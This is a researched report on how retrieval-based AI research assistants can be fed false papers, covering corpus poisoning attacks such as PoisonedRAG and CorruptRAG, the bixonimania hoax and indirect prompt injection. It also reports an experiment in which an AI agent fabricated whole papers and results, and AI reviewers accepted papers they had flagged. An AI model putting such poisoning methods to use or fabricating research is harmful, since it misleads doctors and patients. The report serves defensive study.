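# Security vulnerabilities of AI research assistants that search the scientific literature

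## How AI research assistants find papers, and what an attacker could want

An AI research assistant is a system built on a language model that searches scientific papers and answers questions with citations. Users ask questions in ordinary language and get back anything from a paragraph to a report of many pages. A language model on its own writes from what it absorbed in training and may invent sources when asked for them. Research assistants therefore first fetch documents relevant to the question and give them to the model to answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG reduces invented sources, but the answer now depends on documents that strangers wrote and a search system picked.

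### One question, from search box to citation

Suppose a doctor asks whether a common sleeping pill raises the risk of falls in people over seventy. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, give an unusually full account of what happens next. They built an assistant of that name, mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and they write the basic process as one line:

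$$y, C = G(x, R(x, D))$$

Here *x* is the question and *D* is the corpus, the documents the assistant can search. *R* is the retriever, which picks passages from the corpus, and *G* is the language model, which takes the question and the passages and produces the answer *y* with its citations *C*. An outsider can't normally change the question, the retriever or the model, but can influence the corpus, because it consists of what other people have published.

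OpenScholar's corpus held 45 million open-access papers up to October 2024. Asai and colleagues split each paper into 250-word blocks and attached the title to every block, producing 234 million passages. The system therefore ranks passages rather than whole papers, so a confidently worded claim from a discussion section can reach the model without the limitations stated two pages earlier.

Software has to extract a paper's text before splitting it up. Most papers circulate as PDFs, which store characters and their positions on the page but often don't record which column or paragraph they belong to. Extraction software reassembles the characters into running text and may scramble tables or drop figures. A text-based system then works with the extracted text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page.

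The assistant uses embeddings to find the few passages about sleeping pills and falls. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A passage about hip fractures among nursing-home residents on sedatives should therefore have an embedding close to that of the doctor's question, even if the two share almost no words. A search model that ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the question's is called a dense retriever. OpenScholar computes the embeddings of its passages in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and retrieves the 100 nearest passages.

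The system adds papers to the pool through two more searches. For the first, the language model turns the doctor's question into keywords, because the search service of Semantic Scholar (Ai2's free index of papers) handles long questions poorly. The system takes ten papers for each keyword, ranked by citation count. For the second, it sends the original question to a web search engine, limited to academic sites such as the preprint server arXiv and the biomedical index PubMed, and takes the top ten results. *OpenResearcher* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes another assistant, which rewrites vague questions and splits complicated ones into sub-questions, each with its own search. To be found, a paper may therefore have to match queries that a machine wrote.

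At this stage there are between a hundred and a thousand candidate passages, too many to give the language model, so a reranker narrows them down. The retriever embeds the question and each passage separately, while the reranker processes them together and gives the pair a relevance score. Asai and colleagues trained their reranker on relevance grades from 1 to 5 generated by another language model, Llama 3 70B. They also keep at most three passages from any one paper and include the paper's scaled citation count in the score.

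None of these steps tests whether a passage is true. The closest thing to a test of quality is the citation count, which puts a recently planted paper at a disadvantage because it has few citations or none. But the dense retriever doesn't use citation counts, so a new paper can still reach the candidate pool on its wording alone.

The model then drafts an answer with markers that tie claims to passages. It writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if it finds a gap while commenting, and revises. Finally, it checks that the retrieved passages support each claim that needs a citation, and adds any missing citations. This check doesn't test whether the passages are true, so if one of them comes from a fraudulent trial that reports the pill is harmless, a sentence repeating that result will pass.

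Not every assistant ties its citations to claims in this way. In OpenResearcher, a separate tool links sentences in the answer to the retrieved text by matching words. Such a link shows that a sentence resembles the retrieved text. The model probably drew on that text to write the sentence, but the link doesn't prove it.

Readers have decent reasons to trust an assistant's answers. Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 that experts had written, and they preferred OpenScholar's 70 percent of the time when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51 percent when it ran on its developers' own small model. Its citations were about as accurate as the experts'. But citation accuracy measures whether the cited passage supports the sentence, and a planted passage can do that too.

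### Three kinds of assistant, and the libraries behind them

Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, are the most familiar kind. They use whatever a web search returns, so one answer about sleeping pills can draw on a journal article, a press release and a supplement seller's blog. A chatbot can also search a specialist database. Claude, for example, can search the papers indexed by Consensus, a literature search company, through a connector described in Anthropic's *Consensus*, a listing in the company's directory of add-ons for Claude. Anthropic warns there that it does not control which tools outside developers offer and cannot verify that they will work as intended or stay unchanged.

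Dedicated literature tools, such as the commercial products Elicit and Consensus, search papers and little else. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar was succeeded by ScholarQA and then by the report writer in Asta, Ai2's current assistant. Ai2 says Asta breaks a query into parts, searches for papers and then follows citations through the citation graph, the network formed by papers and the references between them.

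The best account of how Consensus works comes from someone outside the company, the librarian Aaron Tay. His *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* describes a combined keyword and embedding search that returns about 1,500 results. Consensus then reranks them by relevance and by what it calls research strength (citation counts, recency, journal reputation), and its "pro" setting keeps the top 20. Tay considers this design fairly standard in the industry.

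A deep research agent is an assistant that plans sub-questions, searches repeatedly and writes a long report. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, find that these agents increasingly follow the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. OpenAI's commercial version, described in *Deep research in ChatGPT*, proposes a research plan that the user can edit, then searches the public web and the user's uploaded files and connected apps. Users can restrict the search to specific sites, and OpenAI states that deep research reads from connected apps but does not write to them. Ai2's DR Tulu is another deep research agent.

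These categories overlap. Kong and colleagues count Elicit among the deep research agents. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists ChatGPT's deep research as an assistant but notes that it already does some of what agents do, and treats autonomy as a continuum. For security, a product's label matters less than what it can read and how many rounds of searches it runs.

The makers of these assistants disclose a fair amount about what their tools can read. Elicit names its source databases on a help page, and Ai2's *Agent Tools* gives the size of the corpus behind Asta. Singapore Management University's library service, SMU Libraries, has published its own account of Consensus.

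| Assistant | Where it searches | Stated size | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed | 138 million papers | Elicit |
| Consensus | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed | over 400 million papers; about 200 million by another count | Anthropic; SMU Libraries |
| Asta | Ai2's own literature graph | over 225 million papers, 12 million of them in full text | Ai2 |
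| OpenScholar | open-access papers, plus keyword and web search | 45 million papers | Asai and colleagues |
| ChatGPT deep research | public web or chosen sites, uploaded files, connected apps | no fixed size | OpenAI |

These tools can read only a small part of the literature in full. Asta has the full text of about one paper in nineteen. Elicit uses only the title and abstract when a paper is behind a paywall and the user has no subscription it can use. Tay reports that Consensus often does the same, especially in the humanities and social sciences. A model that sees only an abstract cannot detect that the methods section is nonsense. This helps forgers, because a plausible abstract takes much less work to write than a plausible paper.

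AI research assistants also tend to search the same few indexes. Elicit and Consensus both draw on Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. *Medea*, an AI agent for biomedical research, searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A false paper in one of these indexes can therefore turn up in several products, so comparing Elicit's answer with Consensus's does not give a reader two independent opinions. Elicit updates its corpus weekly, so a false paper may appear there soon after it is indexed.

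Searching a broad corpus has real value. Rajit and colleagues (2025) looked for 1,249 papers from clinical guidelines in several databases. OpenAlex had 98.6 percent of them and missed no high-quality papers, while PubMed had 93.0 percent and missed nine high-quality ones. Elicit cites this study and has a commercial interest in the result, but there is a real trade-off between keeping out bad papers and losing good evidence when a tool searches a narrower corpus.

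### What an attacker controls, sees and wants

A threat model states who might attack a system, with what access and to what end. Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) offer one for science in general in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*. Their main concern about retrieval is poisoning, which means adding or altering documents or data so that a system that uses them goes wrong. They write that an attacker who poisons a connected database such as PubMed or arXiv could lead an assistant to cite fabricated findings in a literature review or to recommend harmful treatments. The paper is a perspective with no retrieval experiments of its own, and it describes possible attacks without estimating how often they happen. The researchers also say that biomedicine has no established benchmark for this kind of attack.

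Poisoning a search corpus differs in practice from poisoning training data. False training data changes the model itself, and its effects are hard to find and remove. A false document in the search corpus takes effect as soon as the assistant retrieves it, without changing the model, and it stops affecting new answers once someone deletes it from every index that holds a copy.

In the simplest case, an attacker might control one paper, such as a preprint or an article in a journal with lax editors. A document that an attacker puts where an assistant may find it is called a planted document. An attacker could also control a dataset, and honest researchers may analyse it and publish the resulting error under their own names. Against a chatbot or a deep research agent, an ordinary web page may be enough. An attacker might also control the output of a tool, such as a connector that returns search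 results to the model. Whoever runs the connector decides what the model reads, and Anthropic's warning leaves users to judge whether to trust that operator.

An attacker usually cannot see the doctor's question, the other passages that the retriever found, or the inside of the model, but can partly make up for this. Questions about medicines are predictable, and anyone could guess that people will ask about sleeping pills and falls. Anyone can also open an account, ask the assistant the question and see which papers it cites. Ai2 has released OpenScholar's model, data and retrieval index so that scientists can inspect them, and an attacker could use the same files to test an attack in private. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the system's internals and black-box if the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Most attacks on commercial assistants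 would have to be black-box, perhaps after practice on an open system of similar design.

The pill's maker might want the assistant to answer that there is no added risk, and a rival might want it to answer that there is. Someone else may want to keep an inconvenient study out of the answer by planting papers that rank above it. If Consensus keeps 20 papers, the study in twenty-first place has no influence on the answer. OpenScholar's cap of three passages per paper limits how much one planted document can contribute, but it would do little against a batch of ten.

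Creating doubt may be an attacker's easiest goal. An attacker who cannot outweigh ten solid studies might still, with one or two contrary papers, change an assistant's answer from "yes" to "the evidence is mixed". This is a conjecture about how assistants weigh conflicting sources.

Other attackers would want the private data an assistant can read. Chaturvedi and colleagues list unpublished results, pharmaceutical trial data and patients' health information among the material at risk. Such an attacker needs an assistant with access to private files, and would plant instructions for the model instead of false findings, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's deep research can only read from connected apps, so it can't leak data by writing to them. But an agent that also opens web pages could still leak data in the requests it sends to other people's servers.

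For an attack on the answer to succeed, several things have to go right in a row, and it helps to write them out:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{in corpus}) \times P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used}) \times P(\text{believed})$$

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each were one half, a made-up figure, the attack would work one time in sixteen. Experiments report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal as the study defines it, but these rates often cover only some of the steps. A researcher who gives a false paper directly to a model measures only the third factor, so a rate of 90 percent in that experiment would not mean that nine in ten real attacks succeed. However, an attacker can leave a planted document in place without further effort or expense, and every question on its subject gives the attack another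 chance.

### When nobody is attacking

The doctor can also receive a false answer even if no one intends it. The model may cite a paper that does not exist, misread a real one, or accurately report one that is wrong or has since been retracted by its journal. TMC Library, which serves the Texas Medical Center in Houston, describes Consensus as a search engine that uses AI "to summarize real scientific papers". This offers some reassurance that the papers exist, but not that their findings are correct.

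Error and attack should be discussed together because both put false evidence in front of a reader who trusts the citation. The doctor can't tell from the finished answer which one happened, and the patient who falls is no better off if it was an error. Kong and colleagues point out that a misattributed result in a literature review also passes unnoticed into the ideas and papers that build on it.

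Honest errors and attacks respond differently to countermeasures. A model that misreads dosage tables will keep misreading them at roughly the same rate, which a developer can measure and work to reduce. An attacker looks for the questions on which the assistant is weakest and changes tactics when a filter goes up, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is poor evidence of safety under attack. The remedies differ too. Kong and colleagues identify the main difficulty of AI literature review as faithfulness, meaning whether each claim goes back to a source that really supports it. Better faithfulness would fix many honest errors, but it would not help against a planted trial of the sleeping pill, because a perfectly faithful assistant would summarise the trial correctly and cite it by name.

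## How false papers enter the literature that assistants search

An assistant can retrieve a false paper only after someone has put it into the corpus. This is the first factor in the formula above, and it may well be the easiest for an attacker to satisfy. There are many places to publish a scientific paper, and most of them check that a submission looks like science without checking that the work was done.

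### What each entrance checks

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before any journal has reviewed them, are the most open of the reputable routes into the literature. Moderators at servers such as arXiv check that a submission fits the subject and has the form of a scholarly paper, but they don't repeat the analysis or ask for the data. A preprint can be online within days. Researchers use the servers for this speed, which also helps forgers.

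Journals add peer review, in which other researchers read the paper before publication, but some journals handle so many papers that thorough review seems doubtful. *Cureus is a very strange journal* (Ernst, 2026) reports that Cureus, a medical journal owned by Springer Nature, published about 50,000 papers in 2025, which is roughly 137 a day. Cureus describes quality and ethics reviews at several stages and promises to investigate suspected misconduct. According to Ernst, Clarivate, which runs the citation database Web of Science, paused its indexing of the journal over concerns about article quality and then removed it. Cureus loses its impact factor as a result, which may put authors off. The removal is less help to people who use AI research assistants, because none of the tools described earlier lists Web of Science as a source.

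False case reports can get past established publishers too. In 2025 the Wolters Kluwer journal *Medicine* published a report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. According to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, volunteers who look for fraud in published papers suspected that the images came from a 2015 April Fools' joke. The journal retracted the report a week after press coverage, along with five others that shared authors with it. The authors could not supply the necessary documentation, according to the retraction notice quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), a site that follows such cases. Apparently nobody had insisted on seeing it before publication. Reviewers mostly judge the manuscript and rarely see patients' records.

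Paper mills, businesses that write papers to order and sell places on the author list, put false papers into the literature at scale. Their customers usually want a line on a CV and may not care whether anyone believes the paper, but it still ends up in the same corpus as legitimate research. Some journals don't seem to check that their authors exist. For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts* (2025) describes a chemistry review from that year with three authors whose names, one fraud-hunter noted, only imitate Ukrainian ones. Another fraud-hunter had already flagged around a hundred irrelevant references in the review and alleges that the people cited had paid for them.

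A hijacked journal is a website that someone sets up under the name of a real journal to collect fees from authors, some of whom don't know it is a copy. Its operator can publish papers without any review. In May 2024, Retraction Watch listed more than 250 hijacked journals. If a search tool ranks papers by journal and identifies the journal by its title, it can rank a paper from a hijacked journal as if the real one had published it.

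Academic social networks let members upload files without requiring anyone to review them first. Google Scholar, the most widely used free search engine for papers, also has no editors deciding what to include; its software crawls the web and indexes documents that look scholarly. James Heathers, a scientist who investigates errors and fraud in published research, found about 200 near-identical papers there. Google Scholar is not a named source for any of the dedicated assistants described earlier, so it probably affects them indirectly, when a researcher finds a bad paper there and cites it in a good journal. Near-copies in any index would get around a limit on passages per paper, such as OpenScholar's, unless the system also removed duplicates.

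### A disease invented to test chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tested several of these routes with a disease she had invented, as Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* in April 2026. She called it bixonimania, and it supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. In an interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she had been teaching medical students where language models get their data and wanted a case she could follow through the whole system.

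She and her team started with two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. They then submitted two papers to Preprints.org, a free server supported by the publisher MDPI, and both passed its approval step. (Some accounts place the papers on SciProfiles, an academic social network, but the records are on Preprints.org.) The server received the first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by "Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues" (2024), on 15 April, approved it ten days later and put it online on 26 April. It received the second, *Bixonimania*, by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep" (2024), on Saturday 4 May, and the paper was online on Monday 6 May.

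The preprints should not have passed even a quick reading. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* explains. His employer, Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, does not exist, and neither does the city. The disease's name ends in "mania", a psychiatric suffix that no eye doctor would use. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. A reader with a little subject knowledge could also have noticed that the trial's "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and that the participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI. The reference list includes two papers on bixonimania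 from 2023, the year before Osmanovic Thunström invented it, and anyone who looked them up would have known that something was wrong.

Most of the jokes, however, are in the body of the papers or at the end. The first preprint's abstract describes a rare disorder that affects about 1 in 90,000 people and a machine learning model that detects it with 92 percent accuracy. Apart from the wavelengths, it reads like hundreds of other abstracts. An assistant that had only the abstract would have had very little reason for suspicion. The server's page carried a notice that the paper had not been peer-reviewed, but this might not have reached the model either, because a system that cuts papers into passages doesn't necessarily keep such notices.

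Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, dates that answer to 13 April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed the disease to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist. Perplexity put its prevalence at one in 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

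In November 2024 the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. The three dermatologists found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time in front of screens. While discussing this, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited one of the preprints. The claim is a single sentence in a long paper, and it probably appealed to them because it supported their result. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their citations and don't read what they cite, as aicentral reports in *Bixonimania*. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened here.

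Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication and only after *Nature* had contacted the journal. According to Hindustan Times, the editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or provenance. *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic and colleagues for "fabricated and non-authentic content", after 23 months online. The server also took down the other preprint.

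### How much the bixonimania case proves

If To Vima is right about 13 April, Copilot gave its answer about the disease before the server had received either preprint, when only the Medium posts existed. The posts were then four weeks old, which is very little time for them to enter a released model through training, so Copilot probably found them by searching the web or simply went along with the question. Perplexity's answer included the figure of one in 90,000, which appears in the first preprint's abstract. A model would hardly have guessed that figure, so it must have come from the preprint or from a page that had copied from it.

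For the other answers, nobody can say whether the false information came from training data or from live search. Osmanovic Thunström designed the project around training data, and she mentions Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But she also notes that chatbots now read the internet in real time. The source matters because withdrawing the preprints could not remove false information about the disease from a model already trained on it.

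The project also had no control, such as a second invented disease with an equally medical-sounding name that nobody had posted anywhere. Chatbots sometimes accept whatever a question presupposes, so some might have described the second disease just as confidently. This objection applies to the answers in which the user supplied the name. It doesn't apply to Perplexity's figure, and it applies only weakly to the cases in which the chatbot brought up the name itself.

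Those last cases took some persistence. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and said she had been spending a lot of time at a screen, and after some further suggestions they arrived at bixonimania. How often conversations ended that way is unknown, so the case can't be used to estimate an attack success rate. It also doesn't support the claim, which spread online in May 2026, that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. As aicentral points out, that number is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

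Osmanovic Thunström did not test dedicated literature tools, so her result can't be applied directly to them. A tool that searched only papers would have missed the Medium posts. It could have found the preprints if its index included them, and from November 2024 it could have found a peer-reviewed paper that endorsed them. She believes this paper made language models more confident about the disease. She may be right, but chatbots had already been repeating claims about the disease for seven months by then.

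There was also no genuine paper on bixonimania, so anyone who searched for the name would find only her material. An attacker who wanted to change an assistant's answer about sleeping pills and falls would have to compete with decades of real studies. The case is therefore good evidence about new names and neglected subjects, but weak evidence about well-studied ones.

Chatbots now answer questions about bixonimania differently. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reported that in April 2026 ChatGPT was already calling the disease probably made up or fringe, while Perplexity still described it as emerging. About a month after the *Nature* report, ChatGPT told a Hindustan Times columnist that it did not recognise the term. The change may be due to the many web articles that now explain the hoax, rather than to better filtering. A less amusing forgery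 would not attract such articles.

### When the reviewer is also a machine

Peer review is the main thing that separates a journal from a preprint server, and a journal that receives more papers than it can find reviewers for has a reason to let language models help with reviewing. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models acting as reviewers would stop fabricated research. They gave an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 topics in AI research and had it write complete papers without doing any experiments. The agent invented results, drew figures from them and wrote the text to fit. It used either one of five strategies, such as claiming very large improvements or hiding a gap in a proof, or all five at once.

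Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper independently, and the researchers averaged their overall scores. To decide what score should count as acceptance, the researchers had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A threshold of 7 came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7 percent. A looser threshold of 6.667 was the lowest score at which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers, as estimated from the real submissions. Each reviewer gives a whole-number score, so the two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer.

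| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

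The figures at the stricter threshold are a fairer comparison with a real conference than the 82 percent featured in the paper's abstract. At that threshold, even the least successful strategy got invented research accepted about as often as ICLR accepts real submissions, and the most successful one did so twice as often.

The reviewers also often gave acceptable scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. Depending on the strategy, o3 gave acceptable scores to between 26 and 52 percent of the papers it flagged. For o4-mini the range was 50 to 100 percent, but those percentages are based on only a handful of papers.

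Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication and tested them on 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28 to 44 percent at the stricter threshold. Half the papers were genuine, so some of that increase may have been justified, but the warnings clearly weren't keeping papers out. The best detector was o3 when it wrote a review and checked for fabrication in the same pass. It identified 82 percent of the invented papers but also flagged 45 percent of the real ones. Its overall accuracy was 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other two models did no better than 56 percent in any version of the test.

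Those false alarms would make o3 impractical for screening submissions. If 2 of every 100 submissions to a journal were fabricated, editors would receive about 46 warnings at o3's rates, and 44 of them would be about genuine papers.

Real journals may accept false papers more or less often than the AI reviewers in this experiment did. The experiment left out human reviewers, who might have asked for code or data, and it covered only AI research. The three reviewing models are also no longer current, and newer ones may accept fewer false papers. But the agent had no information about the reviewers and never revised a paper in response to their comments, while a determined forger could learn about the reviewers and make such revisions. The study measures only acceptance by AI reviewers, so it doesn't show that any assistant would retrieve these papers or treat them as true. A forger can also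 post a paper as a preprint without persuading a reviewer.

### Moderation, and arXiv's sanctions

Publishers and preprint servers do remove some false papers once they learn about them. Preprints.org acted three days after the *Nature* report, and *Medicine* acted a week after the press coverage. In both cases, and in that of Cureus, outsiders reported the problem. An inconspicuous forgery about a real drug might never get a journalist's attention.

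When a server withdraws a paper, it also can't remove copies held elsewhere, including any that an assistant's developer has already split into passages and stored. The bixonimania trial carried a Creative Commons licence, as open-access papers normally do, which allowed anyone to copy and redistribute it.

Checks before posting would help more, and some would take little effort. Software could look up every reference, compare the listed institutions with a register of real ones, and hold back any paper that failed either test until a person had read it. Both tests would have caught the bixonimania papers, but neither would catch a forger who copied genuine references from a review article and claimed to work at a real hospital. Osmanovic Thunström deliberately made her papers easy to catch, so catching them is only a minimum standard for a server.

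In 2026 arXiv went further and introduced sanctions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. This is a sensible response to carelessness, because unchecked AI text often contains visible signs, such as references that don't exist, that moderators can act on without judging the science. The threat should also deter people who need arXiv for their careers. It is too early to know much about the effect. A good estimate would need counts of bad submissions before and after the change, and would have to account for authors who became better at hiding their use of AI.

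Sanctions are less effective against deliberate forgers, because they depend on the server knowing who people are. Izgubljenovic was an invented author with no career to lose, and whoever invented him could have invented another the next day. A server could demand stronger proof of identity, but that would burden independent researchers and people at small institutions, whose honest papers would then arrive later or not at all.

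Jiang and colleagues suggest a reviewing rule that avoids some of these difficulties by connecting the warnings to the decision: a paper that draws an integrity warning should not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. At the false-alarm rates they measured, this would create a great deal of extra work, and they caution that such warnings may fall disproportionately on authors who are not native speakers of English. Even a journal that managed all this would keep a false paper out of only its own pages, and an assistant that searches the open web could still find the paper on a blog.

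## How a planted document gets retrieved and ranked

A false paper can affect an assistant's answer only if the search picks it out from millions of other documents and it passes every later selection step until the language model reads it. Whether it does depends mainly on its wording and, in some tools, also on its citations, journal and date.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic theory of these attacks. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, then adds a few texts to the corpus so that the system will give that answer. In the harder version, the attacker can't read the corpus or query the retriever or the model.

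Each planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever picks the text for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when it reads this text and nothing else. In the notation used earlier for OpenScholar, with *p* for the planted text and *y′* for the false answer:

$$p \in R(x, D \cup \{p\}) \quad \text{and} \quad G(x, \{p\}) = y'$$

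The second condition only roughly predicts success, because a text that by itself leads a model to the attacker's answer may fail to do so alongside four others that contradict it.

The two conditions can also conflict. A text that only repeats the question is very similar to it but contains no answer, while a persuasive false story may differ too much from the question for the retriever to pick it. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text two parts, one for each condition. An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question itself as the first part.

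PoisonedRAG tested planted texts with two parts: the target question and a passage supporting a false answer. The tests used Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. When the planted texts contained only the question, they took every retrieved place, but the model gave the false answer to just 3 percent of the questions. When they contained only the false passage, they took about half the places, and the model gave the false answer to 69 percent of the questions. With both parts, that figure was 97 percent.

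Planted texts succeeded 91 to 99 percent of the time against Google's PaLM 2 model across three question collections, with corpora of up to 8.8 million texts. This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that five planted texts among millions succeed about 90 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

The figure was measured on an older model. For each question, the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of the five texts that the model read were planted. The questions also had short factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

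### What happens when true texts compete

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, where it succeeded for 62 percent of the targeted questions on Natural Questions. They attributed the difference from the original result mainly to the change of model. They then added five relevant, correct texts to the corpus for each question, and more in a further version.

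They also tested CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). CorruptRAG plants only one text per question, so each text has to be persuasive enough to work on its own. The table gives results for the stronger of its two variants.

| Question collection | Attack | Original corpus | Five true texts added per question | More true texts added |
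|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS MARCO | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

In the original corpus, the retriever had found only one correct text for most questions. Adding true texts pushed planted texts out of the top five results, reducing their share of those results on Natural Questions from nearly all to about half. The true texts also weakened the planted texts that remained, so PoisonedRAG produced its false answer only 11 percent of the time.

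This helps a doctor who asks about sleeping pills and falls, but it helps less with questions about a rare disease or a new compound, where five good papers may not exist. CorruptRAG's 44 percent on the largest version of MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, shows that competition from true texts isn't always enough to stop an attack.

Using newer models or retrieving more texts helped less. Zhang and colleagues tested the PoisonedRAG attack on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and it succeeded 54 to 76 percent of the time on the original corpus. Retrieving up to 30 texts instead of five made little difference on that corpus, because most of the additional texts were irrelevant.

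An attacker may also want the assistant to give no answer. Zhang and colleagues tested planted texts meant to make the model refuse. Two of these attacks succeeded for about 85 percent of questions on the original Natural Questions corpus. With five true texts added per question, the same two attacks succeeded for 5 percent or less.

The generation condition seems easy to meet in medicine when a model reads only false text. In *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bondarenko and Viehweger (2024) tested four models on 2,400 biomedical questions without using retrieval. The models' average accuracy was 78 to 80 percent when given correct excerpts from PubMed abstracts, 54 to 65 percent with no text, and 16 to 19 percent when given false text. But the instructions let the models assume the text was accurate, and all four models are now old.

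### Planted texts in 225 medical searches

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested only whether a planted document would be retrieved. Their attacker attaches a target text to a question and puts the combined text in the corpus. The attack succeeds if a search for the question ranks the planted document first or second. Success means that a model would probably read the document, but not necessarily that its answer would change.

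Xian and colleagues tried every combination of the following:

- **Three corpora:** medical textbooks (about 126,000 passages), the clinical reference work StatPearls (301,000 passages) and a random sample of 2 million PubMed abstracts.
- **Three dense retrievers:** Contriever, a general model; SPECTER, a model for scientific papers; and MedCPT, a biomedical model whose developers trained it on PubMed searches.
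- **Five question sets:** three from medical examinations and two from biomedical research, with between 500 and 4,183 questions each.
- **Five kinds of target text:** invented personal data, invented diagnoses, and three kinds of false passage made with the PoisonedRAG method.

That makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 combinations. Many of the target texts had nothing to do with medicine, such as one stating that the Dutch wear purple on their national holiday.

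The planted documents ranked highly anyway. Averaging the published rates over the 75 combinations for each retriever gives 89 percent for SPECTER, 87 percent for MedCPT and 77 percent for Contriever. Xian and colleagues describe the three retrievers as similarly vulnerable, which is fair for SPECTER and MedCPT. Specialist training clearly didn't protect those two. But Contriever's rate was only about 60 to 65 percent on two of the five question sets.

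An attacker will rarely know exactly how someone will phrase a question, so Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the users' questions while the planted documents kept the original wording. They ran this test only on the textbook corpus and three of the question sets. Each table cell gives the average over the five kinds of target text, first with the exact question and then with the reworded one.

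| Question set | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 99%, reworded 97% | 99%, reworded 92% | 100%, reworded 92% |
| MMLU-Med | 82%, reworded 65% | 86%, reworded 73% | 82%, reworded 70% |
| PubMedQA | 98%, reworded 94% | 92%, reworded 88% | 82%, reworded 97% |
| MedMCQA | 82% | 85% | 65% |
| BioASQ | 95% | 97% | 62% |

Rewording had only a slight effect on MedQA, but rates on MMLU-Med fell by 12 to 17 points, and Contriever's rate on PubMedQA rose by 15 points. Xian and colleagues call the effect slight and don't explain the odd increase.

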